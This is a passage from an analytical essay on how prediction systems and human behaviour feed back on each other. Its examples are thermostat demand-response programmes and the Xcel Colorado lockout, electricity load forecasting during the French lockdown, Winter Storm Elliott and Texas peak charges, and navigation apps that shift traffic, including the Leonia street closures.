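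Customers can also leave altogether. Parks Associates (2025), a market research company, estimates that about 4 million American households with smart thermostats are in a demand response programme and 2.7 million have left one. This means about 40 per cent of those who ever joined have left, though some probably just moved house. In *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*, a white paper Parks Associates produced with a company that runs such programmes, 35 per cent of consumers said they barely noticed a difference during an event.

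It is unclear whether people tire of repeated demand response events. *Towards Affordable Energy* (2026), a simulator for testing demand response, makes the plausible assumption that acceptance falls with each consecutive day of events. In *Data-driven modelling of energy demand response behaviour* (2021), Antonopoulos, Robu and colleagues looked for changes over time in a large Australian trial that paid households to use less energy at peak times. They found no evidence that the households learned to respond better.

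### What a thermostat setting reveals

Google advertises that its Nest thermostats "learn what temperatures you like". Such software can use the schedule, manual changes, the indoor temperature and sometimes a motion sensor. A simple version would estimate the preferred temperature for each hour and move that estimate partway towards each new manual setting. A utility could fit a second model to predict who will override an event. Antonopoulos and colleagues predicted households' responses from features such as their heating system and air conditioning, and they list choosing participants for events as one use of such methods.

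Overrides contain information about comfort. Blonz and colleagues found that the gap between the actual and programmed temperatures grew quickly just before people overrode the thermostat. But people also act for other reasons. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short phone surveys to adults in 20 American homes, some of them prompted by a change to the thermostat. Of 220 explanations for recent actions, including adjusting the thermostat, opening windows and changing clothes, 47 per cent were at least partly about something other than temperature, such as a routine or another person's wishes.

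Only one answer mentioned money, but cost may still matter, because someone who cannot afford cooling may leave the thermostat alone and never trigger a survey.

This creates a problem for any software that treats a setting as a preference. Suppose a household would like a temperature L if cooling were free, and chooses the setting S that minimises

a(S − L)² + mc(H − S)

Here H is the outdoor temperature, c is the cost of each degree of cooling, m is how much a dollar matters to the household, and a is how much it minds discomfort. The first term is discomfort and the second is the burden of the bill. The best setting is

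S = L + mc/(2a)

The thermostat records S but none of the quantities that produced it. The second household in the table below prefers the same temperature as the first but values a dollar five times as much.

| Household | Setting at full price | Setting at half price | Setting if cooling were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can afford cooling | 76°F | 75°F | 74°F |
| Cannot afford much cooling | 84°F | 79°F | 74°F |
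| Likes a warm house | 84°F | 83°F | 82°F |

The second and third households look identical at full price, but the utility could tell them apart by changing the price or by asking them. If it offered free cooling for one evening, the second household would turn its thermostat down by ten degrees and the third by only two.

Research on comfort has the same difficulty. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Pricing* (Blonz et al., 2021), an earlier account of the Ontario study, used indoor temperatures and cost savings to calculate households' "revealed preference" between comfort and money. The interpretation matters little for a change of a quarter of a degree, but the measure would treat a rise from 72 to 76°F and a rise from 84 to 88°F as equally uncomfortable.

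### Minimising overrides in a heatwave

A controller might have to save 600 kilowatts with as few overrides as possible. It can call on 1,000 homes set to 76°F and 1,000 set to 84°F because the people there cannot afford more cooling. Each cooler home saves 1 kilowatt if nobody overrides the change, but 30 per cent do, which is the upper end of the range Pathak and colleagues cite for direct load control. The expected saving is therefore 0.7 kilowatts per home. The hotter homes use less cooling, so each saves only 0.7 kilowatts without an override. But only 5 per cent override, because doing so raises the bill and might forfeit the reward, so the expected saving is 0.665 kilowatts per home.

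The controller would need 857 of the cooler homes, with 257 expected overrides, or 902 of the hotter homes, with only 45, so it chooses the hotter homes. If it raises their setpoints by four degrees, people who were already too hot spend the evening at 88°F, while those in the cooler homes stay at 76°F.

The next day's data again show few overrides in the hotter homes and contain no events from the cooler ones. Retraining produces the same model, which is performatively stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, and the controller picks the same households for as long as the heatwave lasts. The model's predictions are accurate throughout. However, the number of overrides is a proxy objective, and it does not measure the danger to an older person who stays in a hot room to save money.

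This example is hypothetical, and a controller designed only to maximize savings would choose the cooler homes. A utility can also prevent the outcome by rotating events among all participants and capping the indoor temperature regardless of the customer's usual setting.

### The Colorado lockout

On a Tuesday in August 2022, when temperatures were in the 90s, Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings of about 22,000 Colorado customers and blocked the customers from lowering them. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that the lock lasted for hours. One customer found his thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F, and others said on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

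The customers belonged to a programme called AC Rewards, which paid $100 for joining and $25 a year. Under its terms, as quoted by TheBlaze, they could opt out of events at any time, but on rare occasions "system emergencies may cause a control event that cannot be overridden". Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine told Denver7 that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning, and that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had been unable to override an event. A spokeswoman said in the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* that customers knew about the possibility when they enrolled.

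Some customers did not know that Xcel could control their cooling. The man with the locked thermostat said he had no idea it could happen. A week later, another man told Denver7 that he had never joined the programme and had received no notice. A woman in Greeley had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken. She was not in AC Rewards, but ten years earlier she had joined Xcel's older programme, which uses switches. Romine agreed that the company should look for ways to communicate better, and said there might be more events if the heat continued.

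Xcel's agreement contained a valid term, but one sentence about rare occasions is weak evidence of informed consent when the same paragraph promises an opt-out at any time. Easier enrolment may have contributed. According to an Xcel Energy notice about an evaluation of the programme, a new online process helped to triple enrolment between May and August 2020, to over 12,000 devices.

The lockout did not obviously lead to new rules. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year, but did not mention the lock or how many customers had left. The current enrolment page, run by EnergyHub, tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time" and mentions no emergency exception. The old terms contained a similar promise, so Xcel may still have the power to lock thermostats. In 2023, according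 to the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission, Xcel asked to raise the maximum reduction it could impose on air conditioners in that state from 50 to 60 per cent, and to 80 per cent in a severe grid emergency.

### Which kinds of control people accept

People can be open to remote control of their heating. In *Taking Charge*, Fell (2016) surveyed 2,002 British bill-payers and found that a tariff allowing limited remote control of their heating was significantly more popular than time-of-use tariffs. Tariffs with changing price periods were the least popular, but an option to automate the response made them as acceptable as those with fixed periods. In a later field trial with heat pumps, Fell found that acceptance depended on ease of use and a working override, and that pre-heating could make homes too hot.

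In American surveys, people preferred changing the temperature themselves to having it controlled remotely. Energy Central reports that 79 per cent said they would probably adjust their own heating for a small payment, against 59 per cent who would let the energy company do it. For air conditioning, the figures were 60 and 31 per cent. These results do not contradict the British ones, because the British respondents were choosing between remote control and variable prices. But all of these answers probably overstate how many people would enrol, since fewer than 5 per cent of the Californian car owners accepted managed charging even for $40 a month.

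### What an override costs the operator

British rules let people override the delay on a car charger, even though the delay usually just means the battery fills later. Being able to override matters more for cooling, because only the resident knows whether a baby or someone ill is in the room. However, overrides also make the saving less certain.

If each air conditioner that stays off saves 1 kilowatt, locking 22,000 thermostats would save 22 megawatts. If customers could override the control and 73 per cent participated, as in Texas, the saving would be about 16 megawatts. To make up the difference, the operator would need about 8,100 more customers, not many more than Xcel recruited in nine months of 2022.

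If 22,000 customers decide independently and each has a 27 per cent chance of overriding, the number of overrides is easy to predict and will nearly always be between 5,800 and 6,100. The main risk is a shared cause, such as the third day of a heatwave or an alarming news report. If half the customers overrode the event, the saving would fall to 11 megawatts, and an operator would have little warning from records of milder days. According to ecobee, the Texas programme delivered a median of 99 per cent of the capacity it had offered, which suggests that an operator can allow for overrides in advance. But the median does not show what happens on the worst day, which is what operators worry about most.

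Public appeals can also persuade households to turn down their thermostats. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, studied a gas shortage in Michigan caused by a fire at a storage facility during extreme cold in January 2019. The utility's emails, social media posts and media appeals had almost no effect on thermostats. At 10.30 p.m. the state sent an alert to mobile phones asking people to set their thermostats to 65°F or below, and households began to respond within five minutes. Compared with neighbouring states, the share of homes at or below 65°F rose by 10 percentage points on average and by as much as 20. Furnaces ran about 6 per cent less, and with further cuts by industry the gas system did not fail.

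Xcel's lock covered only about 1.7 per cent of the 1.3 million electricity customers that Boston 25 News says it has in Colorado. An appeal that persuaded 10 per cent of those customers would involve nearly six times as many households as the lock did, though many have no air conditioning, and the response in Michigan weakened before the emergency ended. Xcel made such an appeal in August 2025, asking customers to set thermostats to 78°F or higher until 10 p.m. (Xcel Energy, 2025), during an emergency that the Colorado General Assembly attributes to high temperatures and a power plant outage.

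A lock may still be justified as a last resort, when the operator would otherwise have to disconnect whole districts. Disconnection would shut off fans and medical equipment as well as air conditioning, and a house held at 78°F is much safer than one without power. A reasonable rule would guarantee the override in ordinary events and allow a lock only to avoid disconnections, and only if the customer had agreed to it separately and the utility had warned them. Cooling should also resume automatically above a fixed indoor temperature.

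## Forecasting demand when habits change

When demand threatens to exceed supply, operators lock thermostats and appeal to the public to use less power. They forecast demand to avoid such emergencies. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company in the south-eastern United States, works on three timescales. It uses a long-range plan to help decide which power stations to build, a seasonal forecast to guide trading in the energy market, and a ten-day forecast to help decide what to buy for the next day and which plants to run (TVA, 2023).

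All of these forecasts rely on people behaving much as they did before. When behaviour changes, newer data may correct the forecasts, make no difference, or make them worse, depending on the reason for the change.

### What goes into a forecast and what an error costs

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe the type of model that their employer EDF, France's main electricity provider, used as its leading forecasting tool. A generalised additive model adds up the separate effects of the calendar, the weather and recent use. Slightly simplified, theirs is

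demand = a + b × (demand yesterday) + c × (demand a week ago) + f(time of year) + g(temperature) + error

The values of a and b differ for each day of the week, and f and g are curves fitted to past data. Each half-hour of the day has its own version of the model.

If the forecast is too high, power stations stand idle, which costs money. If it is too low, the operator may run out of reserve and have to disconnect customers, which costs far more. Operators therefore schedule more generation than they expect to need. Suppose a megawatt of reserve costs $20 an hour and each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $10,000. An extra megawatt is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. For a forecast of 100,000 megawatts with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the operator needs about 5,800 megawatts of reserve for forecast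 errors alone. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the reserve. To set the reserve, the operator has to know how large its errors are, and it usually estimates this from past data too.

### The French lockdown

France's lockdown began on 17 March 2020, though behaviour had already changed the day before. Electricity use fell, and working days came to look like Saturdays. Models that were normally wrong by about 1 per cent were wrong by around 5 per cent in the first few weeks, and experts had to correct them by hand. The models overestimated demand, which is less dangerous than underestimating it.

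Some of the error arose because the model scaled up Sunday's demand to predict Monday's. For years, demand had usually risen when offices opened on Monday, but in lockdown the two days were much more alike.

Obst and colleagues fitted their model to data from 2012 to August 2019, then tested several ways of adapting it. One was a Kalman filter, which keeps the shape of each curve but multiplies it by a factor that changes after every reading:

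new factor = old factor + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The gain determines how quickly the model adapts. If demand drops from 60 to 54 gigawatts and stays there, a model that corrects a tenth of its error each day is still 2.9 gigawatts too high after a week, while a model that corrects half has almost no error left. But in ordinary times, a random error of 2 gigawatts would move the faster model's forecast by 1 gigawatt and the slower model's by only 0.2. The researchers addressed this trade-off by raising the filter's uncertainty on the day the lockdown began, which increased the gain just when old data had become unreliable.

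| Method | Average error, September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Model adjusted using Italian data | not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
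| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Italy locked down a week before France, so its data showed how French demand might change. On the first two days, the model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the ordinary model. The adjusted model did badly later because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

The Saturday model was poor on its own, but adding it to the combination cut the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent, because its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high. The combination gave more weight to whichever methods had recently improved its forecasts, so it could rely more on the Saturday and Italian models at first and on the adaptive ones later.

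By May the forecasts were nearly as good as before the pandemic, which is strong evidence that fast adaptation works when people settle into new habits. In the first month, though, even the best method had about twice its normal error. An operator would also have done slightly worse than these figures, because Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. A gradual move to working from home, unlike a lockdown, has no known starting date, so nobody would know when to raise the gain.

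### Winter Storm Elliott

In December 2022 the demand forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high. Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to most of the eastern United States. On 23 December the temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 49°F to 7°F.

FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), conducted with the reliability body NERC, examined eight grid operators' forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, made one, two, three and four days ahead. Only eight of these 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25 per cent for 23 December and 8.51 per cent for 24 December, although many operators aim for 3 per cent or less. One operator's day-ahead forecast was as much as 11.6 per cent too low, according to Power Magazine.

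PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, published its own figures in *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023):

| Date | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% |
| 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 7.2% |

Several operators in the south-east had to disconnect customers, cutting more than 5,400 megawatts in total, the most that operators had ever ordered in the eastern grid. Forecast errors contributed, but broken power stations mattered much more. At the worst moment, 90,500 megawatts of generation had failed unexpectedly. PJM underestimated demand by about 9,000 megawatts and lost about 47,000 megawatts of generation, but it avoided disconnections through emergency measures and a large reserve.

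The evidence does not show what share of the forecast error came from behaviour and what share from the weather. When some operators reran their models with the actual temperatures, the forecasts were still wrong, so bad weather forecasts were only part of the cause. But the remaining error does not measure the effect of behaviour, because the models had little or no data on such cold. For example, a heat pump switches to electric resistance heating in severe cold, so a home can use up to four times as much electricity at −10°F as at 32°F, even if its owner has not touched the thermostat. A model fitted to milder winters cannot distinguish this increase from a change in habits.

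Most operators expected people's behaviour over the Christmas holiday to reduce demand, as it usually does, but the reduction did not appear. PJM had overestimated holiday demand in the past and had recently changed its methods to correct this, which may have made its underestimate larger this time. Its model used data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which covered only three Christmases. Two of them were during the pandemic, and Christmas Eve did not fall on a Saturday in any of the three years.

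PJM's other prediction, of how much customers would cut their demand when asked, was worse. On the evening of 23 December it called on customers in its demand response programmes. The companies that managed them estimated a cut of 4,336 megawatts, but PJM got about 1,100. The next morning it expected about 7,400 megawatts and got 2,400. One likely reason is that some businesses had already closed for the holiday and had little left to turn off.

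### When a forecast moves the peak

Forecasters did not cause the lockdown or the storm. Some network charges, however, give customers a reason to act on the forecast itself. Under coincident peak pricing, a customer's share of network costs depends on its use at the moment when the whole system's demand is highest:

charge = total cost × (customer's use at the peak ÷ system demand at the peak)

*Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2019) reports that these charges often exceed 20 per cent of a participating customer's annual electricity costs. When the charge is monthly, nobody knows for certain which hour it will be based on until the month ends. Large customers therefore try to predict the peak, often with alerts from the operator or a private forecasting company, and cut their use when they expect it.

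Suppose the forecast shows demand of 100 units in one hour and 98 in the next. Customers cut 5 units in the first hour, bringing demand down to 95. The second hour is now the peak, and customers pay the charge on their full use in it. The charge has still lowered the system peak from 100 to 98. But if customers postpone the 5 units to the second hour instead of giving them up, demand in that hour rises to 103, and the peak is higher than if nobody had responded.

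If the operator retrains the model on this result and it predicts a peak in the second hour next time, customers cut their demand in that hour instead. Demand is then 100 in the first hour and 93 in the second, so the first hour is the peak again. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between the two hours and misses the peak every time.

Dividing the cut would work better. With 3.5 units off the first hour and 1.5 off the second, both hours come to 96.5. An operator could encourage this by publishing the probability that each hour will be the peak, provided that customers divided their cuts in the same proportions. But their response would change the probabilities. Suppose the gap between the two hours varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. If the operator gives the first hour a 70 per cent chance of being the peak, its actual chance becomes 50 per cent. If the operator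 then publishes 50 per cent, the chance becomes 84 per cent, and publishing each new figure in turn gives 24 and then 99 per cent. If the operator instead publishes the average of its first forecast and all the chances measured since, the forecast moves from 70 to 60 and then to about 63 per cent, where it matches the actual chance.

### Peak charges in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, uses this kind of charge for transmission costs. It measures customers' use at one peak in each month from June to September. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the total cost at about $5.72 billion, or roughly $67,000 for each megawatt used at the peaks. This is far more than the price of the energy, so shutting down during a peak can be worthwhile even when the shutdown is expensive.

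Many of the customers best able to respond are data centres and cryptocurrency mines. Texas had about 4,479 megawatts of large flexible loads in 2023, and most of them actively adjusted their use. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 megawatts of such loads on ERCOT's peak day that year. Each customer's total energy use for the day was fixed, but the customer could move it between intervals, within a limit on its power. Customers responded either to each other's latest plans or to the average of each other's past plans.

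Responding to the average reduced the peak by a mean of 5.53 per cent across the simulations, and by at least 4.91 per cent in each. Responding to the latest plans reduced it by a mean of only 2.15 per cent, and raised it by 1.08 per cent when customers could draw at most 20 per cent more power than usual, because they moved their demand into the same intervals. The flexible load of 5,000 megawatts was only about 5.9 per cent of peak demand, so the best result, a reduction of 5.85 per cent, means that nearly all of that load had left the peak.

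Zhang and colleagues then simulated customers who follow alerts. Each customer shut down completely in the two intervals that a forecaster ranked most likely to be the peak, and partly in some of the others. When the ranking did not account for this response, the shutdowns lowered the original peak but new peaks formed nearby. A second forecaster calculated what demand would be after everyone had followed the first ranking, and ranked the intervals on that basis. Peak demand fell most when some customers followed each forecaster. This makes sense, because the second forecast assumes that customers follow the first, and would be wrong if they all switched to the second.

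The simulated customers are identical, and the energy price is the only drawback they face when they shift their electricity use. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that earlier peak charges had barely affected the shape of demand recorded in 2023, which is doubtful because so many large users in Texas already respond to those charges. The results show how alerts can cause herding, but they don't measure how often it happens in Texas.

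There is better evidence that the charge changes behaviour. A review by the consultancy Charles River Associates, in ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026), found that the charge drives most demand response in the state. Zhang and colleagues say the exact time of the peak has become harder to predict since 2024, because more customers respond and batteries have become common. The title of Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* also points to batteries.

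But the review also found that the charge does not target peaks in net load, the demand left after wind and solar power, when the grid is under the most strain. Total demand is a poor proxy objective when it peaks at a different time from net load. A data centre may then shut down on a sunny afternoon, when total demand is highest, and return after sunset, when supply is tighter.

The charge also moves costs between customers. The total to recover stays the same, so other customers, including households that cannot easily respond, pay whatever a data centre avoids. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (2025), which modelled Texas customers as if all responded strategically, found that those who benefited most tended to have a large effect on the peak and low costs of shifting their use.

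### When newer data helps

Frequent retraining suited the lockdown because the new habits lasted long enough for the model to learn them. It could not have helped much with Winter Storm Elliott, because the worst of the cold lasted only a few days and the most useful records were of rare cold spells from many years earlier. Most of the operators used only three years of data, and a rolling three-year window would have dropped Elliott itself by the end of 2025. Forecasters preparing for extreme cold therefore have to keep older records.

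An operator can also add a margin to its forecast when the weather is outside the range of its model's training data. Two of the eight operators in FERC's inquiry did this, and they had the lowest errors for 24 December. Neither a margin nor more historical data solves the problem of the moving peak, because the model has to include the customers' response.

To tell these situations apart, an operator can start by rerunning its forecast with the actual weather. If the error disappears, it came from the weather forecast. Otherwise, the operator can check which hours and customers account for most of it. The lockdown changed demand on every working day, whether or not anyone had predicted a peak. A response to a peak forecast should appear mainly in the hours named in the alerts, and among customers who pay the charge. Large sites usually have their own meters, so the operator can check this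 directly.

Alerts tend to fall on the hottest afternoons, so a model that handles heat badly could produce similar errors. Texas offers a useful comparison because its charge applies only from June to September. Customers have no peak charge to avoid on a hot day in late May, or on a fairly hot day at the end of June if demand was much higher earlier in the month. If large customers cut their use only on days that could set the peak, the charge is probably the reason.

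Forecasting companies could test this more directly by sending different rankings to randomly chosen customers. This would also spread out the response, as in the mixed simulations, but customers who got the less accurate ranking might reasonably object to paying more.

Computing loads can combine both kinds of change. Suppose cryptocurrency mines with a total demand of 3,000 megawatts earn $80 from each megawatt-hour they use, and shut down whenever electricity costs more than that. The operator's model learns that the mines are off when electricity costs $100. If the price of the currency then doubles, mining stays profitable until electricity reaches $160, and the next time electricity costs $100, demand is 3,000 megawatts above the forecast. The forecast did not cause this change, and retraining would eventually correct for it, but an operator that also tracked the currency's price could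 anticipate the change before the first error.

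## Apps that direct people through a city

When a navigation app sends drivers around a traffic jam, they can create a new one, much as large electricity users in Texas can create a new peak by all avoiding the one in the forecast. The app uses past traffic records and the positions and speeds of its users' phones to estimate the travel time on each stretch of road, then recommends the quickest route. Drivers who follow the advice slow traffic on the roads they join and ease it on the roads they leave, and the app uses the new speeds in its next recommendation. The roads are public, but a private company holds the behaviour model and most of the data.

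### Two roads between the same towns

Suppose 3,000 cars leave one town for another every half-hour. The short road takes 10 minutes when it is empty, and every 100 cars add a minute. The long road is wide and always takes 30 minutes. If x cars take the short road, the travel times are

short road: 10 + x/100 minutes

long road: 30 minutes

If every driver picks the quicker road, the short road fills until it carries 2,000 cars and takes 30 minutes, the same as the other road. This is the user equilibrium, in which no single driver can save time by switching roads.

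The system optimum is the split with the lowest total travel time. Here, 1,000 cars take the short road, which then takes 20 minutes. The average journey falls from 30 minutes to 26.7, and no driver's journey takes longer than before. But each of the 2,000 drivers on the long road could save almost ten minutes by switching, so the split will not last unless something keeps them on the long road.

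An app that finds each user the quickest route pushes traffic towards the user equilibrium. At that point, one more car on the short road delays each of the 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total, but the travel time the app shows the driver doesn't include that delay.

New roads can make the equilibrium worse, a result known as Braess's paradox. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) uses the standard example. Drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide stretch that always takes an hour and a narrow stretch that takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half of them do. They split evenly, and the journey takes 90 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time connects the two narrow stretches. Each driver gains by using both narrow stretches, so everyone does, and the journey takes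 two hours. An app that reveals a little-known shortcut could have the same effect as building one.

### When the information is late

Suppose 150 more cars take the short road in the next half-hour for every minute it was quicker in the last, and 150 fewer for every minute it was slower. Starting from 1,600 cars, the count goes to 2,200, 1,900, 2,050 and 1,975, and eventually settles at 2,000.

However, the app cannot measure a whole journey until the car arrives. Suppose this makes its travel times another half-hour old. If 1,600 cars take the short road in each of two successive half-hours, the numbers in the next five are 2,200, 2,800, 2,500, 1,300 and 550. The swings grow until they range from none of the 3,000 cars to all of them, and the road's travel time varies between 10 and 40 minutes. If only 50 cars switch for each minute of difference, the number on the short road settles at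 2,000 despite the delay. Smaller steps steady an electricity price based on late meter readings in much the same way.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, showed that swings can persist even when drivers have instant information and can change route at every junction. They proved that the equilibrium in their model is marginally stable, which means that a small disturbance stays small but may never die out. In their example, two identical roads are both jammed and release cars at a fixed maximum rate. Let r be the share of arriving cars that take the first road, z the number of cars by which the second road's queue exceeds the first's, and λ the rate at which cars arrive. Then

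rate of change of z = λ(1 − 2r)

rate of change of r = r(1 − r)z

If the first road has the shorter queue, drivers start switching to it. By the time the queues are equal, most drivers are choosing the first road, so its queue becomes the longer one and drivers start switching back. Traffic keeps swinging between the two roads, and the swings don't shrink. On free-flowing roads, a busier road also releases more cars, which damps the swings, so they continue at full size only while both roads stay jammed. If fewer cars arrive than the two roads can carry together, the queues eventually clear.

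Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose restoring stability by controlling how quickly drivers react, which an app could do by changing how often it updates its advice. They prove that this works if more cars leave a road as its travel time rises, but a road already at capacity does not meet that condition. They also compared their model with sensor readings from two parallel Californian freeways on one day in March 2020. The modelled and measured traffic densities looked similar, but one day's readings cannot show that apps caused the pattern.

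Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, change the information itself. In their model of parallel routes, the app displays a number u for each route, which drivers treat as its travel time. The share of drivers who choose a route moves towards

e^(−ηu) ÷ the sum of e^(−ηu) over all routes

where η measures how strongly drivers respond. Two conditions together guarantee a single, stable equilibrium without congestion. The first is

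λ ≤ F_j × e^(η × lowest u_j) × the sum over all routes i of e^(−η × highest u_i)

for every route j, where F_j is the most traffic that route j can carry while still flowing freely. In words, no route may receive more traffic than it can carry, even when its displayed time is at its lowest and the others are at their highest. The second condition limits how steeply the displayed time may change with traffic density:

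steepest slope of u < 2μ/(λη)

Here μ is the lowest rate at which any route's outflow rises with its density. If drivers become twice as responsive, the displayed time may change only half as steeply.

In a simulation where drivers were shown the true travel times for five routes, the fastest route became congested once η reached about 8. Garjani and colleagues designed travel information that kept all five routes flowing at an η of 20, but it was inaccurate even though the design penalised departures from the truth. By their formulas, the fastest route would take about 3.8 units of time when the app displayed 6, and the slowest would take 8 when it displayed 6.8. The researchers recognise that drivers may stop relying on such information, and anyone who times a familiar journey could discover the error.

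### Six navigation services in three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome to estimate the effects on whole cities. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services, one of which is also designed to save fuel. They then raised the share of drivers using a service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each step ten times with different drivers.

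When few drivers used a navigation service, traffic spread over slightly more roads. Above a threshold of 25 to 50 per cent of drivers, traffic became increasingly concentrated. The share of carbon dioxide emissions from main roads, which make up about 6 per cent of the network, rose sharply.

| City | Road segments in use at full adoption | Main roads' share of emissions, from no adoption to full adoption | Emissions per car in heavy traffic |
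|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% fewer | 18% to 36% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 4–7% fewer | 10% to 26% | Down 19–22% at full adoption with Google and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing |
| Rome | 10–14% fewer | 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service |

In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above the level without navigation, with Bing causing the largest increase, 9.1 per cent. TomTom's fuel-saving service followed the same pattern as the others, since a route that saves fuel for one car may not save fuel when thousands take it. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions.

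Concentrating traffic on fewer roads is not always harmful. On an artificial grid where every car made the same trip, emissions kept falling as more drivers used the fastest route, even though this concentrated the traffic. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions stopped falling because the fastest routes met at the same junctions.

The size of these effects depends on how people drive without an app, which Cornacchia and colleagues had to assume. Their unassisted drivers misjudge the time on each road segment by a random factor of up to five. This scatters them over many streets, so their routes are almost certain to become less varied when they switch to an app. The results were similar with maximum factors of three and seven. The simulated services also chose routes based on typical traffic, so they never responded to jams they had caused. Cornacchia and colleagues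 expect that including this feedback would increase the concentration of traffic. But live rerouting also sends some drivers away from jams, so it could either increase or reduce the concentration.

### Does spreading traffic out help?

Measured travel times give some support to the idea. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, scored trips in 56 cities from 0 to 10. The score is the number of routes that take at most 30 per cent longer than the fastest, multiplied by how little those routes overlap. Using TomTom data, they classed the 5 per cent of trips with the worst rush-hour delays as congested. About 12.5 per cent of trips with scores near 0 were congested, compared with 2.2 per cent of those near 10. This correlation does not show what would happen if an app spread drivers over the alternatives.

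The evidence on that question comes from simulations. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model in which replacing selfish routes with socially optimal ones cut the time lost by 15 to 30 per cent. Carissimo and colleagues steered simulated drivers to the optimum in Braess's network using only recommendations, but these drivers were simple learning programs.

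Field experiments are difficult because a company that runs one sees only its own users and because traffic never repeats exactly. A large trial would also need the drivers' consent and the city's cooperation.

Spreading traffic out can conflict with what residents want, even if it shortens journeys. These models count an empty residential street as spare capacity, but the people who live there park on it, walk to school along it and sleep beside it.

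### The side streets of Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reported that drivers had cut through the town for decades, but that apps such as Waze had recently been sending thousands of cars a day through it. In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 side streets to through traffic at peak times and left three main roads open, according to BTPM (2018). Residents displayed tags, and other drivers faced a $200 fine unless they were going to an address in the town.

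Waze changed its map to show the closures, and the police chief told the Butler Eagle that the company had been "extremely helpful", which mattered in a town with 18 police officers. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance, so much of its effect probably came from the signs and the apps. Yet a woman from neighbouring Englewood said in CBS News' *I Totally Changed My Life* that she had twice been "denied" when she tried to drive in. A doctor there had moved his first appointments from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m. because of the closures.

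Jacqueline Rosa, a commuter from nearby Edgewater, sued Leonia that January, and the state's Department of Transportation later joined the case (Bariso, 2018, *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). On 30 August the judge, Bariso, ruled the ordinances void because they affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and Leonia had not obtained the department's approval. Leonia argued that he should void them only for the streets next to Grand Avenue, but he declined to "pick and choose". Because the ruling was based on the missing approval, it did not settle whether a town may reserve its streets for local traffic. Leonia had to tell the navigation companies that the streets were open. In September it passed two new ordinances, one for streets that meet state roads and one for the rest, and planned to submit the first for approval.

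Few traffic figures are public. Leonia's mayor, Judah Zeigler, told The Press Group that 4,000 vehicles a day used Fort Lee Road, and 12,000 when traffic backed up at the bridge. He said the aim was only to move traffic to the main roads, never to reduce it. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that the closures calmed the side streets but gives no counts. The mayor's figures show how much a jam at the bridge increases traffic on Fort Lee Road, but they do not separate drivers following an app from those who already knew the shortcut, or show how much the closures slowed the main roads.

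An app's travel time counts only the user's minutes. It leaves out the interests of others in the dispute, such as the delay to other drivers, the noise and danger on side streets, and the trouble residents have getting out of their driveways. Leonia's rule also did not account for everyone's interests. Shopkeepers complained of lost customers, and the drivers it turned away had to queue somewhere else.

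### Restaurants that drop out of the data

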